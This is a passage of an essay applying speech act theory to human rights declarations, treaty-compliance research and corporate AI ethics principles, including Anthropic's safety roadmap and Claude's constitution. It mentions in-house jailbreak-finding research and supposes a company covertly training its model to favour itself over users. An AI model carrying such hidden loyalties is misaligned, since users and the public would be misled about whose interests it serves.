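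This doesn't prove moral realism. An expressivist can also condemn slavery in every society, including those that accept it. A cultural relativist can keep the strong version by accepting that the abolitionists were wrong by the standards of their own society, and Coeckelbergh is willing to accept some cultural relativism. But the relativist then has to say that emancipation gave people a moral claim not to be owned, when it seems to have honoured a claim they already had.

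Legal declarations still mattered greatly to enslaved people. The Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery in 1865, took away powers that owners had kept despite decades of moral argument against slavery. If an AI system turns out to be able to suffer, a law like Ohio's won't change that, but it could determine whether anyone can go to court on the system's behalf.

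## Did human rights lose political force when powerful states adopted them?

The Thirteenth Amendment freed people because soldiers and courts enforced it. Nobody could enforce the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948, so what it achieved has depended on who used it and for what. Hu thinks powerful states took over the language of human rights to justify things they already wanted to do, and that companies are doing the same with ethics. Historians disagree about how human rights became so prominent, and political scientists disagree about whether governments that promise to respect them treat people any better.

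### Two histories

Lynn Hunt argues in *Inventing Human Rights* (2007) that once politicians have said that rights belong to everyone, they struggle to explain why a particular group should go without, and that each victory makes the next claim easier to imagine. In revolutionary France, Protestants gained political rights in 1789, Jews in 1790 and 1791, and free Black men in 1792. The government abolished slavery in the colonies in 1794.

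The demand for consistency gave excluded people a good argument, but governments could still ignore it. Enslaved people in Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, backed the argument with a revolt in 1791 and won their freedom there before Paris voted for it. The same revolutionaries in Paris refused women the vote, and Napoleon restored slavery in 1802.

In *The Last Utopia: Human Rights in History*, Samuel Moyn (2010) denies that this story leads to the modern movement. Earlier revolutionaries claimed rights as citizens of a state, and often founded a new state to secure them, whereas modern campaigners try to restrain states from outside. Moyn (2010) says elsewhere that international human rights "became a mass moral cause only in the 1970s". He doesn't deny that the idea has older sources, but argues in Columbia Magazine's *Human Rights* that it wasn't widespread in everyday English before then.

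On this account, the Universal Declaration had little influence at first. The Wilson Quarterly's *A Law Unto Itself* summarises Moyn's view that anticolonial leaders, who wanted self-determination, were "more interested in creating states than restraining them". Human rights gained influence when people lost faith in communism, revolution and the newly independent states. *Human Rights*, Anderson's (2012) review of the book, quotes Moyn as saying that these rival visions "imploded". Amnesty International had pioneered the public shaming of governments. Dissidents in the Soviet bloc, including the Czech playwright Václav Havel, adopted the language of human rights after Soviet tanks ended the Prague Spring of 1968. President Jimmy Carter committed the United States to human rights in his inaugural address in 1977.

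One of the defeated projects was the New International Economic Order, on which the UN General Assembly adopted a declaration in 1974 at the urging of poorer countries, many of them former colonies. They wanted a redistribution of wealth, control over their own resources and an equal say in running the world economy. Jan Tumlir, chief economist of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, complained that nations had once wanted only to choose their own future within a global order, but "now that order itself is to be transcended". Rich countries resisted, and little of the plan was carried out. Hu, following Moyn, thinks human rights then replaced it as a much weaker program for global justice, one that opposed torture and famine but did not try to redistribute wealth.

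Moyn has a better case about when the movement grew than about why. Carter gave his speech less than three years after the General Assembly's vote, and rich and poor countries were still negotiating over the new order in 1981. Human rights may have filled a gap left by other causes, but the timing alone doesn't show that they did. *The Last Utopia*, a critical review in The New Republic, also links the movement to older humanitarian campaigns, whose members wanted people to care about the suffering of distant strangers. The idea of human rights could be old, as Hunt argues, even if the mass movement is new, as Moyn argues.

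### Elliott Abrams and El Salvador

The clearest case of a powerful state using human rights for its own ends is El Salvador's civil war in the 1980s, when President Ronald Reagan's administration supported the Salvadoran government against left-wing guerrillas. Hu attributes about 70,000 civilian deaths to that government. This is close to the usual estimate of deaths in the whole war, but a United Nations commission later attributed the great majority of reported abuses to the army and its allies.

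Elliott Abrams, Reagan's assistant secretary of state for human rights from 1981 to 1985, repeatedly defended the Salvadoran government's record. He treated protecting American-style democracy from communism as the real human rights mission. Hu quotes him as saying that the purpose of American aid was "to permit people who are fighting on our side to use more violence". In 1985 advocacy groups accused him of developing a "human rights ideology which complements and justifies Administration policies".

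Abrams was right that communist governments abused human rights. But he let a prediction about what the guerrillas would do outweigh killings that the army was already committing. The policy also probably came before the moral argument. The United States had helped overthrow Guatemala's elected government in 1954 and had supported Brazil's military coup in 1964, before human rights played much of a part in its diplomacy.

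Congress tried to hold the administration to what it said about human rights. From 1981 it made military aid to El Salvador conditional on the president certifying, every six months, that the country was making progress on human rights. The administration certified this four times, and in 1983 Reagan vetoed an extension of the requirement. Like Searle's umpire, the administration could settle the matter even if it was wrong about the facts, but unlike a neutral umpire, it supported the government it was judging. Still, officials had to defend El Salvador's record in public twice a year, which nobody had demanded over Guatemala in 1954.

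### Who put human rights on the agenda?

The political scientist Kathryn Sikkink thinks critics give powerful states too much credit for the human rights movement. In *Evidence for Hope* (2017), she points out that smaller countries, especially in Latin America, pressed for human rights in the UN Charter in 1945, when the great powers had planned to barely mention them. Delegates from the Americas adopted their own declaration of rights in Bogotá in 1948, months before the Universal Declaration. In the 1970s, activists in Chile and Argentina used human rights against military governments that Washington had supported. If Sikkink is right, Hu exaggerates in saying that human rights have always relied on the approval of Western powers.

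Powerful states did influence the wording, however. *Declaration as Disavowal* (Mackinnon, 2019) uses archives to study how the Universal Declaration's drafters dealt with race and empire. The National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) had sent the United Nations a petition, edited by W. E. B. Du Bois, about the treatment of Black Americans. The drafters debated a right to petition and a right to self-determination, but the final text contains neither. Mackinnon argues that the drafters claimed the American and French declarations as ancestors while disowning the parts that anticolonial movements wanted to carry forward. This account fits neither Hunt's steady unfolding nor Moyn's clean break. It also suggests that a state can weaken a principle while helping to write it.

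### The Helsinki effect

In August 1975 the Soviet Union, the United States and 33 other countries signed the Helsinki Final Act. Soviet leaders wanted the West to accept Europe's post-war borders, and in exchange they agreed to a passage on respect for human rights. The Final Act was not legally binding, so they probably expected the passage to have no consequences for them.

In 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and other dissidents formed a group in Moscow to report on Soviet violations of the Final Act. The next January, Havel and more than 200 other Czechoslovaks issued Charter 77, which listed ways their government was breaking the Final Act and two UN treaties it had ratified. The signers were asking the government to keep its promises, whether or not it had meant them. Both governments could dismiss foreign criticism as propaganda, but they couldn't easily say that about a document they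 had signed.

Communist governments could still imprison people who quoted the Helsinki Final Act. A Soviet court sentenced Orlov to seven years in a labour camp, and a Czechoslovak court sentenced Havel to four and a half years in prison. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005), in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, cite a study by Daniel Thomas, who concluded that governments tend to make such commitments as empty promises but that campaigners can use them to bring about political change. It is hard to say how much the Final Act contributed to the fall of communism in 1989, because the Soviet economy was also failing and Mikhail Gorbachev chose not to send troops to save his allies.

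Moyn can accept most of this, since the dissidents are part of his own account of the 1970s. But it is a problem for the view that a principle loses its force when a powerful state adopts it. The dissidents used human rights to judge their own rulers, and their argument worked because the state had adopted the principle. Abrams, by contrast, mostly used human rights to judge his country's enemies.

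### Counting abuses

A few famous cases can't show what usually happens. Hug and Wegmann (2012) note that scholars who study particular countries tend to find that campaigners considerably improve respect for human rights, while statistical studies have had mixed results. Most of these statistical studies test whether governments behave better after they ratify a treaty, which, unlike a declaration, is legally binding.

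Hathaway (2002), in *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?*, compared 166 countries over nearly forty years in five areas, including torture, genocide and fair trials. Countries that had ratified treaties generally had better records than those that hadn't. But once she allowed for factors such as wealth, war and democracy, ratification was quite often associated with worse records than expected. No treaty was reliably associated with better records, although ratification by full democracies seemed to be. In a later article for general readers, Hathaway named Algeria, China and Turkey among the countries that had ratified the Convention against Torture despite horrific abuses.

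Hathaway's explanation is close to speech act theory. Ratifying a treaty creates law, but it also expresses a position to other countries. If they reward the position and nobody checks how a government behaves, that government can ratify to relieve the pressure for real change. Hathaway was careful about cause and effect, allowing that abusive governments might be more inclined to ratify, or that outsiders might simply learn more about abuses in countries that do. Powell and Staton (2009), in *Domestic Judicial Institutions and Human Rights Treaty Violations*, object that every state would have ratified if doing so really had no drawbacks.

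Some figures in Hathaway's footnotes suggest that governments do consider the drawbacks of making a commitment. Article 21 of the Convention against Torture is optional and lets other states file complaints against a country that accepts it. The table gives the share of fairly democratic countries (those scoring at least 6 out of 10 for democracy) that had accepted each commitment.

| Level of torture | 1 (lowest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (highest) |
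|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratified the Convention | 49% | 60% | 47% | 40% | 51% |
| Accepted Article 21 | 42% | 33% | 18% | 8% | 2% |

The countries with the most torture were as willing as those with the least to promise not to torture people, but hardly any of them agreed to let other states complain about it.

Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui studied 153 states from 1976 to 1999. They used reports by the US State Department and Amnesty International to score each state every year from 1, for systematic terror, to 5, for rare repression. Then they tested how well they could predict the score from how many of six major human rights treaties a state had ratified and how many international non-governmental organisations its citizens belonged to. They controlled for past repression, national income, trade, democracy and population.

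States that had ratified more human rights treaties tended to be more repressive. Guatemala, for example, had ratified all six treaties by 1992, and its abuses reached an extreme in 1994 and 1995. States whose citizens belonged to more international organisations tended to be less repressive. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui call this the "paradox of empty promises". Governments ratify treaties for show, but ratification makes human rights more legitimate, and campaigners can use that legitimacy against those governments.

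The evidence for the harmful half of the paradox is weaker. When Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui controlled for differences between years, the link between treaties and repression was no longer statistically significant, though the link between international organisations and repression was. They also couldn't tell whether ratifying treaties made governments more repressive or only failed to stop the repression.

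Simmons (2009), in *Mobilizing for Human Rights*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. She combined statistics on civil rights, torture, women's rights and children's rights with case studies of Chile, Israel, Japan and Colombia. She found that practices improved on average after ratification, most clearly in countries that were neither stable democracies nor stable dictatorships. Hathaway had seen signs of benefit in full democracies, where Simmons expects treaties to add little, so the two studies disagree about where treaties help.

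All these results depend on measures that may have changed over time. Fariss (2014), in *Respect for Human Rights has Improved Over Time*, argues that monitors now look harder for abuse, look in more places and count more acts as abuse. Amnesty, for example, didn't document forced disappearances in Guatemala until 1976, although state agents had often made opponents disappear in the 1960s. In 1999 the European Court of Human Rights said it might in future classify as torture some acts it had previously called only inhuman and degrading. A government that behaved as it had twenty years earlier could therefore get a worse score.

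Fariss built two statistical models of repression covering 1949 to 2010. In the first, as in earlier research, a given score means the same thing in every year. In the second, the standard behind the annual reports can shift, and the shift is detected using records of mass killings and executions, which researchers revise as new facts emerge. The second model shows that respect for rights has improved since the late 1970s. It also shows a positive link between ratifying the Convention against Torture and a state's respect for rights, whereas the link in the first model is negative.

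The evidence for the positive link is fairly weak. If there were no real relationship, chance would produce a link this strong nearly one time in ten. The evidence for a difference between the two models is much stronger, and that difference casts doubt on the earlier finding that ratifiers behave worse. Fariss says the result doesn't show that the Convention caused any improvement, because governments that respect rights may be more willing to ratify. *The Changing Standard of Accountability and the Positive Relationship between Human Rights* (Fariss, 2017) extended the finding to other treaties. In 2018, Mikhail Filippov and David Cingranelli, who helped create one of the datasets Fariss reinterprets, disputed the correction, arguing that the standard hasn't changed and that human rights haven't improved.

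Fariss's argument also bears on whether states captured human rights by adopting them. States adopted the word "torture", but they didn't control its meaning. Judges and monitors made the standard more demanding over the years, partly by holding states to commitments they didn't think they had made.

Even so, none of this refutes Moyn or Hu. These studies mostly measure abuses such as torture, killing and political imprisonment. Moyn complains that people who once hoped for a more equal world settled for preventing atrocities. A fall in torture would be a great achievement, but it wouldn't show that he is wrong.

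### When a declared right has bound the people who declared it

Other governments rarely enforce human rights treaties, because they gain little by punishing a state for abusing its own citizens. Simmons therefore looks to the citizens, who in her account are more likely to organise around a right when the value of winning it, multiplied by the chance of winning, is high. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people in a settled democracy value one more right at 2 and have a 90% chance of getting it, which gives 1.8. In a harsh dictatorship they might value it at 20 but have a 2% chance, which gives 0.4. People would be most likely to organise in a country somewhere between, where a value of 12 and a chance of 40% give 4.8.

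Simmons thinks a ratified treaty can raise both numbers by persuading people that they are entitled to something and by bringing them lawyers and allies. She cites the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry's research on indigenous women claiming property rights in Hong Kong. The women did much better when they appealed to the UN convention on women's rights than when others could treat the matter as a family squabble.

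People also have to care whether their government keeps its word. *Reflections on Mobilizing for Human Rights* (Simmons, 2012) describes a survey of well-informed people in the United States and Colombia. Simmons asked them whether their government should limit psychological abuse of detainees even if that made it harder to gather intelligence. Half of them, chosen at random, also read that the Convention against Torture bans such abuse and that their country had ratified it. The results suggest that people who know about a commitment expect their government to honour it, though saying so in a survey is easier than protesting.

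Courts also matter, if judges are independent enough to rule against the government. Augusto Pinochet's government in Chile ratified the Convention against Torture, and Simmons notes that later governments used the treaty to hold him accountable. She also cites research by Sikkink and Geoff Dancy that links specific treaty commitments to more human rights cases in domestic courts, and research by Sikkink and Hunjoon Kim that links such cases to better treatment of people afterwards.

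A declared right is most likely to constrain a government when the people it protects can organise, when someone else can judge whether the government has complied, and when an adverse finding would have consequences for it. El Salvador's victims could do little to penalise the US government for its support, and the administration judged compliance itself. The Helsinki dissidents had almost none of these advantages at home. They had an audience abroad, including Western governments that could raise their cases at follow-up meetings, but they still spent years in prison.

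### How far companies resemble states

Hathaway's account of ratification, in which a promise relieves pressure for real change, resembles the charge of ethics-washing against companies. Her figures on Article 21 suggest that a company's willingness to publish principles is probably a weak sign of how it behaves, and that its willingness to let outsiders bring complaints may be a stronger one. Campaigners can also quote a company's words back at it, much as Charter 77 did with the Czechoslovak government's.

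But Simmons explains the success of treaties through features that company principles mostly lack. In most countries a ratified treaty is law, so people can rely on it in court. Ratification usually needs a vote in the legislature, which gives politicians a reason to take the commitment seriously, whereas a company's managers can publish a principle on their own and rewrite it later. Citizens of a democracy can also vote out a government that breaks its promises. Customers have no such vote, though they can often leave a company more easily than citizens can leave a country. Leaving isn't an option for someone whose bank refuses her a loan because of another company's software, since she was never that company's customer. Employees may be the closest equivalent to citizens, because managers depend on them and they can organise.

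In another respect, companies are easier to bind than states. The Soviet Union had no government above it that could turn the Helsinki promises into enforceable law, but legislatures can write a company's principles into law whenever they have the votes. The worry about relieving pressure is therefore more serious for companies than for states. If a published principle persuades legislators that they needn't act, the public may lose a law that courts would have enforced.

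## What kind of speech act is a company's ethics principle?

Governments that ratify a treaty promise something to one another. It is often unclear whether a company that publishes ethics principles has promised anything to anyone, because the page may also contain reports, aims and demands in the same confident tone.

### Reports, promises, aims and demands

Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, publishes dated safety goals and archives the old ones in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). One goal from February 2026 concerned red-teaming, in which a company attacks its own systems to find their weaknesses. Anthropic begins with a report, "Today, we continually test our safeguards against AI misuse". It then gives its opinion that it can develop a method that beats the combined efforts of the hundreds of people in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find ways round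 the safeguards. Finally, it states the goal, "We will establish an internal jailbreak-finding method", with a target date of 1 January 2027 and "moderate confidence" of success.

Sentences with "we will" are the hardest to classify. Suppose a woman tells a friend, "I'll be at the station at six." She may be predicting when her train gets in, telling him her plan, or making a promise. If she arrives at eight, then depending on which she meant, her prediction was wrong, her plan changed, or she broke her promise. Anthropic's sentence reads most naturally as a plan, because the company calls it a goal and admits that it might fail, and people don't usually promise things they are only moderately confident they can do. In October Anthropic announced that it had reached the goal early.

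Google's 2018 AI principles combined aims with pledges. One principle was that AI should be socially beneficial, and Google separately listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons. Google would make progress towards the aim with any product that does a little good, but building a single weapon would break the pledge.

Companies also make demands, though they may phrase them as observations. The American health insurer Cigna stated in a 2014 code of ethics that "it's so important for every employee" to handle financial information lawfully, a passage that Judge José Cabranes quotes in *Singh v. Cigna Corp.* (2019). Because the company can dismiss those employees, the statement is an instruction to them.

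Direction of fit helps to tell these acts apart. If a company that sells software for screening job applicants writes "We test every model for bias" but has skipped some models, the sentence is false, and testing them next month won't make it true today. If it writes "We will test every model for bias", it has to run the tests. If it writes "Models should be free of bias", it can leave the sentence as it is and keep improving the models. If it writes "Employers should check the models they buy", the employers have to act.

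This test doesn't work for the word "committed". "We are committed to fairness" could report the company's attitude, or it could be the act of committing, as saying "I promise" is the act of promising. The ambiguity helps the company, because it can answer critics who accuse it of lying by saying that it was only expressing an aim, and those who accuse it of having no standards by pointing to its commitment.

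Publishing a whole document may also be an act in its own right. *Ethics as doing*, part of the Ethics of AI online course, lists three things that AI guidelines can do whatever their individual sentences mean. They can reassure investors and the public, establish the publisher as an expert whom governments should consult, or serve as a plea for deregulation ("Why should our business be restricted, since we are already so ethical?").

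### What a promise needs

A person makes a promise to someone else, who can release them from it. If a man promises to drive his neighbour to hospital, only the neighbour can let him off. Both need some idea of what would count as breaking the promise. When an organisation makes a promise, the people speaking for it must also be able to commit the people who will run it later.

Alpsancar (2023) argues in *What is AI Ethics?* that AI codes mostly lack agreed rules about who may declare them, who has to follow them, what following them involves, and what happens to those who don't.

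The table applies the conditions to Microsoft's fairness principle, Anthropic's red-teaming goal and a pledge in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the character Anthropic wants Claude to have. In it, Anthropic pledges to preserve the weights of models it has released or used heavily internally. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and a model can't run without them.

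| | Microsoft: AI systems should treat all people fairly | Anthropic: the red-teaming goal | Anthropic: preserving model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is promised? | Nobody named | Nobody named | Nobody named, but Claude is the document's main audience |
| Who can release the company? | Not stated | Anthropic, which modifies its own goals | Not stated, apart from exceptions such as a legal duty to delete |
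| What counts as a breach? | Not stated | No method as good as the bug bounty by the target date | Deleting the weights outside "extreme cases" |
| Does it bind later managers? | Not stated | Until they modify it | Yes, for as long as Anthropic exists |

Microsoft's principle, which is typical, meets none of these conditions. The missing recipient is probably the biggest problem. A company might say it has promised everyone, but then nobody is in a position to release it from the promise. In practice the company releases itself when it changes its mind, and a commitment that the speaker can cancel at will is hard to distinguish from a plan.

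Even a plan can create obligations, though. An engineer might turn down a better-paid job because she believed a company's published principles. If the managers quietly dropped the principles a month later, she could fairly complain that they should have warned her, whether or not they had promised her anything.

A vague principle can still be clearly broken, so vagueness matters less than critics sometimes suggest. A landlord who promises to keep a flat in good order has broken his promise if the ceiling falls in. Similarly, a lending system that rejected every applicant of one religion would violate any serious principle of fairness. The difficulty is that far more cases are disputable, and the company is usually the only judge of them. Anthropic's goal was far more precise than Microsoft's principle, but Anthropic itself set the test, ran the comparison and announced the result.

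A contract that one chief executive signs still binds the next, but a principle on a website doesn't bind later managers unless the company makes it binding. The pledge about weights is better than most in this respect because it includes a duration. Since a company can't keep a promise after it ceases to exist, Anthropic sensibly says only that it will "try to find a way" to preserve the weights in that case.

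Professions have another way to supply the missing conditions. Alpsancar cites Brent Mittelstadt's argument that general principles work in medicine because doctors share a professional identity and answer to strict regulators. A doctor who swears to do no harm also makes a vague commitment, but other people can decide that she has broken it and stop her from practising. Software engineers have no formal profession of that kind.

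### Commitments that stand in for action

An institution can meet all the formal conditions for making a commitment and still not act on it. Sara Ahmed, a feminist scholar who interviewed university diversity workers, calls such commitments non-performatives because they don't bring about what they name. They can also become a substitute for doing it. In *How Not to Do Things with Words*, Ahmed (2016) recalls first using the term at a 2002 workshop in Leeds, during a discussion of how easily universities committed themselves to anti-racism without doing anything to show that commitment.

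One of Ahmed's interviewees worked at a university that required three people on every panel to have had diversity training. The equality and diversity committee decided that all the internal members should have it. The director of human resources said there was no money, and the proposal reached the university's Council with that decision removed. After an external member of the committee protested that the minutes were wrong, the Council decided that everyone should be trained. But people in later meetings kept saying that three was enough. When the interviewee offered to show them the minutes, they looked at her as if she were being stupid, and she told Ahmed that "sometimes you just give up."

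Austin's terms don't easily explain what went wrong. The Council had the authority to make the rule and eventually followed the right procedure, so the decision didn't misfire. It may not have been insincere either. Searle's account of institutions, on which a rule exists only as long as people collectively accept it, explains the case better. Ahmed makes a similar point when she writes that people in the institution must act as if a decision has been made "for it to be made". So although the Council had passed the rule, the university didn't have it in practice.

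A commitment replaces action when people treat the document as the achievement. Another interviewee described colleagues' attitude to race policies as "we've got them now so that's done", and wasn't sure whether this was worse than having no policy. Ahmed suggests that institutions can make some commitments *because* nothing will follow from them. That could be true of a company that promises fairness but would never promise a particular error rate.

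The interviewees' job was to push for change, so they were well placed to see how colleagues blocked it. But we can't infer from the interviews how often policies replace action, or whether the same universities would have done more without the policies. To show that a commitment replaced action, a researcher would have to compare the institution with a similar one that had made no commitment.

Ahmed learned from her interviews that even non-performative commitments can be useful, because "we can show they are not doing what they are saying". If a company has published a fairness principle, an employee who thinks its hiring system is unfair can ask her managers why they aren't following their own policy, rather than only giving her own opinion.

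This qualification is in some tension with Ahmed's claim that such commitments "do not commit institutions to a course of action". If the university had not committed itself, nobody could accuse it of falling short. It seems better to say that the university did commit itself, in the sense that people were entitled to hold it to its word, but that the commitment failed to produce the training. Ahmed describes the danger that people mistake making the commitment for keeping it.

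### How American courts read codes of ethics

American judges have to classify such statements when a company's shares fall after a scandal and investors sue, saying they had believed its code of ethics. To win a fraud case, the investors must show that the company made a false or misleading statement and that a reasonable investor would have thought it important in deciding whether to buy or sell.

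In Retail Wholesale v. Hewlett-Packard (2017), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against investors who sued after the company's chief executive, Mark Hurd, resigned for breaking its code of ethics. The court held that such a code is inherently aspirational, and that it expresses a view about how people should behave without implying that they always do. This is close to saying that the code has world-to-word fit, so a breach doesn't make it false.

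Cigna won a similar case two years later in another appeals court, the Second Circuit. In 2012 it had paid $3.8 billion for HealthSpring, which sold insurance under Medicare, the public health programme for older people. Between April 2014 and December 2015 regulators sent Cigna more than 75 notices about breaches of Medicare rules, and in January 2016 they stopped it from enrolling new Medicare members. Meanwhile, Cigna's code of ethics said "we have a responsibility to act with integrity in all we do". Judge Cabranes, writing for the court, called the code "a textbook example of 'puffery'", the legal term for talk so general that no reasonable person would rely on it.

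Investors had also sued over Cigna's annual report for 2013, in which the company said it had "established policies and procedures to comply" with the rules. That statement is plainly a report, not an aspiration, but the investors lost on that point too. Cabranes contrasted it with an earlier case about Jinkosolar, a Chinese solar panel manufacturer. The company had told investors that it had installed equipment to reduce pollution, that its environmental teams were on duty 24 hours a day, and that it had not incurred penalties. These claims were detailed enough for investors to rely on. So the courts ask whether a sentence describes anything, as a speech act theorist would, but also whether it is specific enough to mislead anyone.

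Some federal judges, however, have since allowed claims over statements in codes of conduct that lawyers would normally call puffery, according to Lightdale, Shapiro and Nguyen. The jewellery company Signet, for example, stated in its code that it based employment decisions solely on merit and disciplined employees for misconduct. Signet argued that the Cigna ruling had settled the matter, but the judge disagreed, according to A&O Shearman's *Southern District of New York Denies Motion for Judgment on the Pleadings*. Signet eventually settled for $240 million. A settlement isn't a ruling, and the investors had also complained about how Signet described its lending to customers. Still, a statement that a company disciplines employees for misconduct describes what the company does, even when it appears in a code of ethics.

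The same distinction arises in consumer cases. *"Higher standard of safety" is puffery even as to child car seats* (Tushnet, 2026) describes a case in which a court dismissed a claim against a car seat manufacturer because general statements about safety "do not create an enforceable promise". Courts have disagreed over Uber's boast of "the safest rides on the road". Some thought it was too vague to mislead anyone, while others thought it made a comparison with other companies' rides that people could check.

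Judges have drawn a similar line in recent cases about AI. Daily Journal reports that in Lamontagne v. Tesla, a court dismissed a suit over the company's self-driving technology, treating words such as "superhuman" as vague optimism and projected launch dates as statements about the future, which American securities law partly protects. Cooley's *2025's Defining AI Securities Litigation* (2026) describes an August 2025 ruling in Dolly v. GitLab, in which words like "we believe" helped protect a software company's statements about AI. In another case, claims that used technical terms survived an early challenge while plain English versions didn't, possibly because judges hesitate to dismiss technical claims they can't evaluate.

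A company faces more legal risk when it describes a product it doesn't have. In 2026 a Delaware judge, Kathaleen McCormick, granted partial summary judgment in a fraud case over exaggerated claims about AI. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chancery Rejects AI Washing and Hype in Fraud Case* (2026), the ruling means that companies or individuals could be liable if they attract investment by falsely presenting their AI as a working product.

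As head of enforcement at the Securities and Exchange Commission, Gurbir Grewal told companies to ask whether their claims about AI "accurately reflect what we are doing" or are "simply aspirational" (Loeb & Loeb, *When AI Marketing Gets Ahead of AI Engineering*, 2026). Grewal used "aspirational" as a criticism, whereas Hewlett-Packard used it as a defence. The two uses are consistent, because an aspiration misleads people only when a company presents it as a fact.

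These AI cases concern claims about what products can do, but their reasoning extends fairly easily to ethics principles. A court would probably treat "AI systems should treat all people fairly" as aspirational. It would be more likely to let investors sue over "We test every model for bias" if the company had run no tests. A person the software had treated unfairly would gain little from that suit, because securities fraud law protects people who bought or sold shares.

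The rulings also give companies a reason to be vague. A lawyer who wanted to keep a company out of court would advise it to write "we aspire to fairness" instead of "we test every model before release", even though the second is more useful to everyone else. Judges reasonably answer that companies would stop publishing codes if every lapse by an employee turned the code into a fraud.

Legislators can discourage vagueness by requiring companies to make specific statements. Cooley's *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (2026) describes state laws that require AI developers to disclose information and that prohibit materially false or misleading disclosures. California's S.B. 53 requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The developer still writes the framework and can change it, but must publish and explain any changes.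 Unlike ordinary principles, the law therefore allows an outsider to act on a breach and sets a public procedure for getting out of the commitment.

### A description that helps to make what it describes

Anthropic's constitution for Claude is unusual because the company uses the text to build the thing the text is about. *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* (Mor, Abend and colleagues) quotes Anthropic's statement that the document "both expresses and shapes who Claude is".

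Like other company documents, the document mixes several speech acts, but it marks the differences unusually carefully. It reports that some Claude models can end conversations with abusive users, and it commits the company to preserving weights. It says that Anthropic is working towards a future in which people treat AI systems with appropriate care, then adds, "We cannot promise this future to Claude." It also apologises for any unnecessary costs Anthropic is imposing on Claude, if Claude is the kind of thing that can bear costs. Searle thought that people who apologise take for granted that they did what they are apologising for, so a conditional apology is odd.

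Most of the text, however, is about how Claude should think and behave. Carlsmith (2026), in *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*, says that such a document at a minimum describes the values and behaviour its makers intend. A model can read it as instructions, but Carlsmith considers its use in creating and grading training data more important. Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, explains that Anthropic used an automated process to reward an earlier model's outputs when they agreed with a shorter set of principles and penalise them when they didn't. For this reason Abiri calls the new constitution "not merely aspirational".

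If the constitution described Claude as honest and Claude lied to a user, Anthropic would treat the lie as a fault in the model and try to train it away. It wouldn't cross out "honest" the way Searle's detective would cross out "bacon". Anthropic acknowledges in the preface that Claude's behaviour "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals". So the passages about Claude's character have world-to-word fit, even though many of them look like description.

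The comparison with an order fits less well. To obey an order, a soldier has to understand it and decide to comply, while training can change a model's weights without the model's agreement. Anthropic does want Claude to agree, though. *Living constitutions* (2026) observes that the company gives arguments for every value and rule, and addresses them to Claude. Anthropic says that imposed values are likely to be brittle, and that it wants to know if Claude comes to disagree with something after reflection.

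This gives the text some fit in the other direction. The company hopes that Claude will "recognize much of itself" in later versions, and Claude models commented on drafts of this one. If a model developed an unplanned trait that the company thought was good, the company could add it to the next version, as an architect might redraw a plan after the builders improved on it. But a model's approval is weak evidence that the text is right, since training on the text is meant to produce that approval.

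A declaration, in Searle's sense, makes something true by saying it, as when an umpire calls a player out. Most of Claude's constitution does not work this way, although it defines a constitution as a document "that creates something". Publishing a sentence about honesty does not make Claude more honest, and whether training does is a question for experiment. The exception is the statement that the constitution overrides any conflicting guideline, because Anthropic has the authority to make that true of its own guidelines by saying so.

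For the public, the same sentences have word-to-world fit, because they also report what Anthropic intends. Carlsmith thinks such a document helps people tell which of a model's behaviours its makers wanted and which are mistakes. It can do that only if the report is true. If Anthropic secretly trained Claude to favour the company's interests over its users', the published text would misstate the company's intentions, regardless of its intended effect on the model.

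World-to-word fit doesn't protect the text from every factual objection either. An essay in Lawfare argues that talk of raising a "good person" distorts what Claude is as much as it clarifies it. Anthropic could reply that it is describing a target, but a target is flawed if it can't be reached, and Anthropic's intentions can't settle whether a language model can have virtues or only behave as if it did.

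Training also affects only Claude, not Anthropic. It may make Claude more like the character in the text, but what the text says Anthropic will do for Claude is an ordinary commitment. Anthropic can revise the document, and if it deleted Claude's weights, it is not clear who would be entitled to complain.

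## Do published principles change what technology companies do?

A company's principle can change what people do even if it binds nobody. An engineer might remember it and refuse a task, or managers might turn down a contract that would make them look like hypocrites. Researchers have looked for such perlocutionary effects in an experiment on software developers and in how well companies kept their promises to the White House. In 2018 Google pledged not to build weapons. It withdrew the pledge in 2025 and signed an agreement on classified military work in 2026.

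### An experiment on software developers

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists, intends its code of ethics "to serve as a basis for ethical decision making". McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested the code on 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in *Does ACM’s Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*

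Participants imagined starting work as lead developer at an invented company. The researchers told about half of them, chosen at random, that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. They told the others that it was based on the ACM code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. In each of 11 situations, participants then chose between two actions or answered that they were unsure. Most of the situations came from questions that programmers had asked online.

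Seeing ACM's code made no significant difference to answers in any of the 11 situations. One situation resembled Volkswagen's "Dieselgate" scandal, in which software cut a car's emissions only when it detected an inspection. Of the professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code said they would write software to cheat a test, as did 21 of the 56 who hadn't. Murphy-Hill still thought that keeping the code up to date was "an admirable thing for ACM to do", according to NC State (2018).

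This is fairly weak evidence against codes in general. With about 50 professionals in each group, a shift of ten percentage points in one situation could easily have gone unnoticed. The comparison group had also heard that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment didn't compare having a code with hearing nothing about ethics. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies from other fields in which people made fewer unethical decisions when they had a code, and two in which a code had no significant effect. They modelled their own study on one of those two, a study of business students.

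The questionnaire also did not test one of the likelier ways a code can work, which is by giving employees a reason to decline unethical work. McNamara and colleagues mention this use, but a developer filling in a form has no manager to refuse or colleagues to persuade, so the experiment mostly tested the code as advice.

Knowing about a real scandal may do more. None of the 19 students who recognised Dieselgate would have written the cheating software, but 12 of the other 44 would have. Never Work in Theory (2022), a site that reviews software engineering research, highlights this finding but warns that the sample was very small. Students who follow the news may also be more careful to begin with.

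### Scoring companies on their promises

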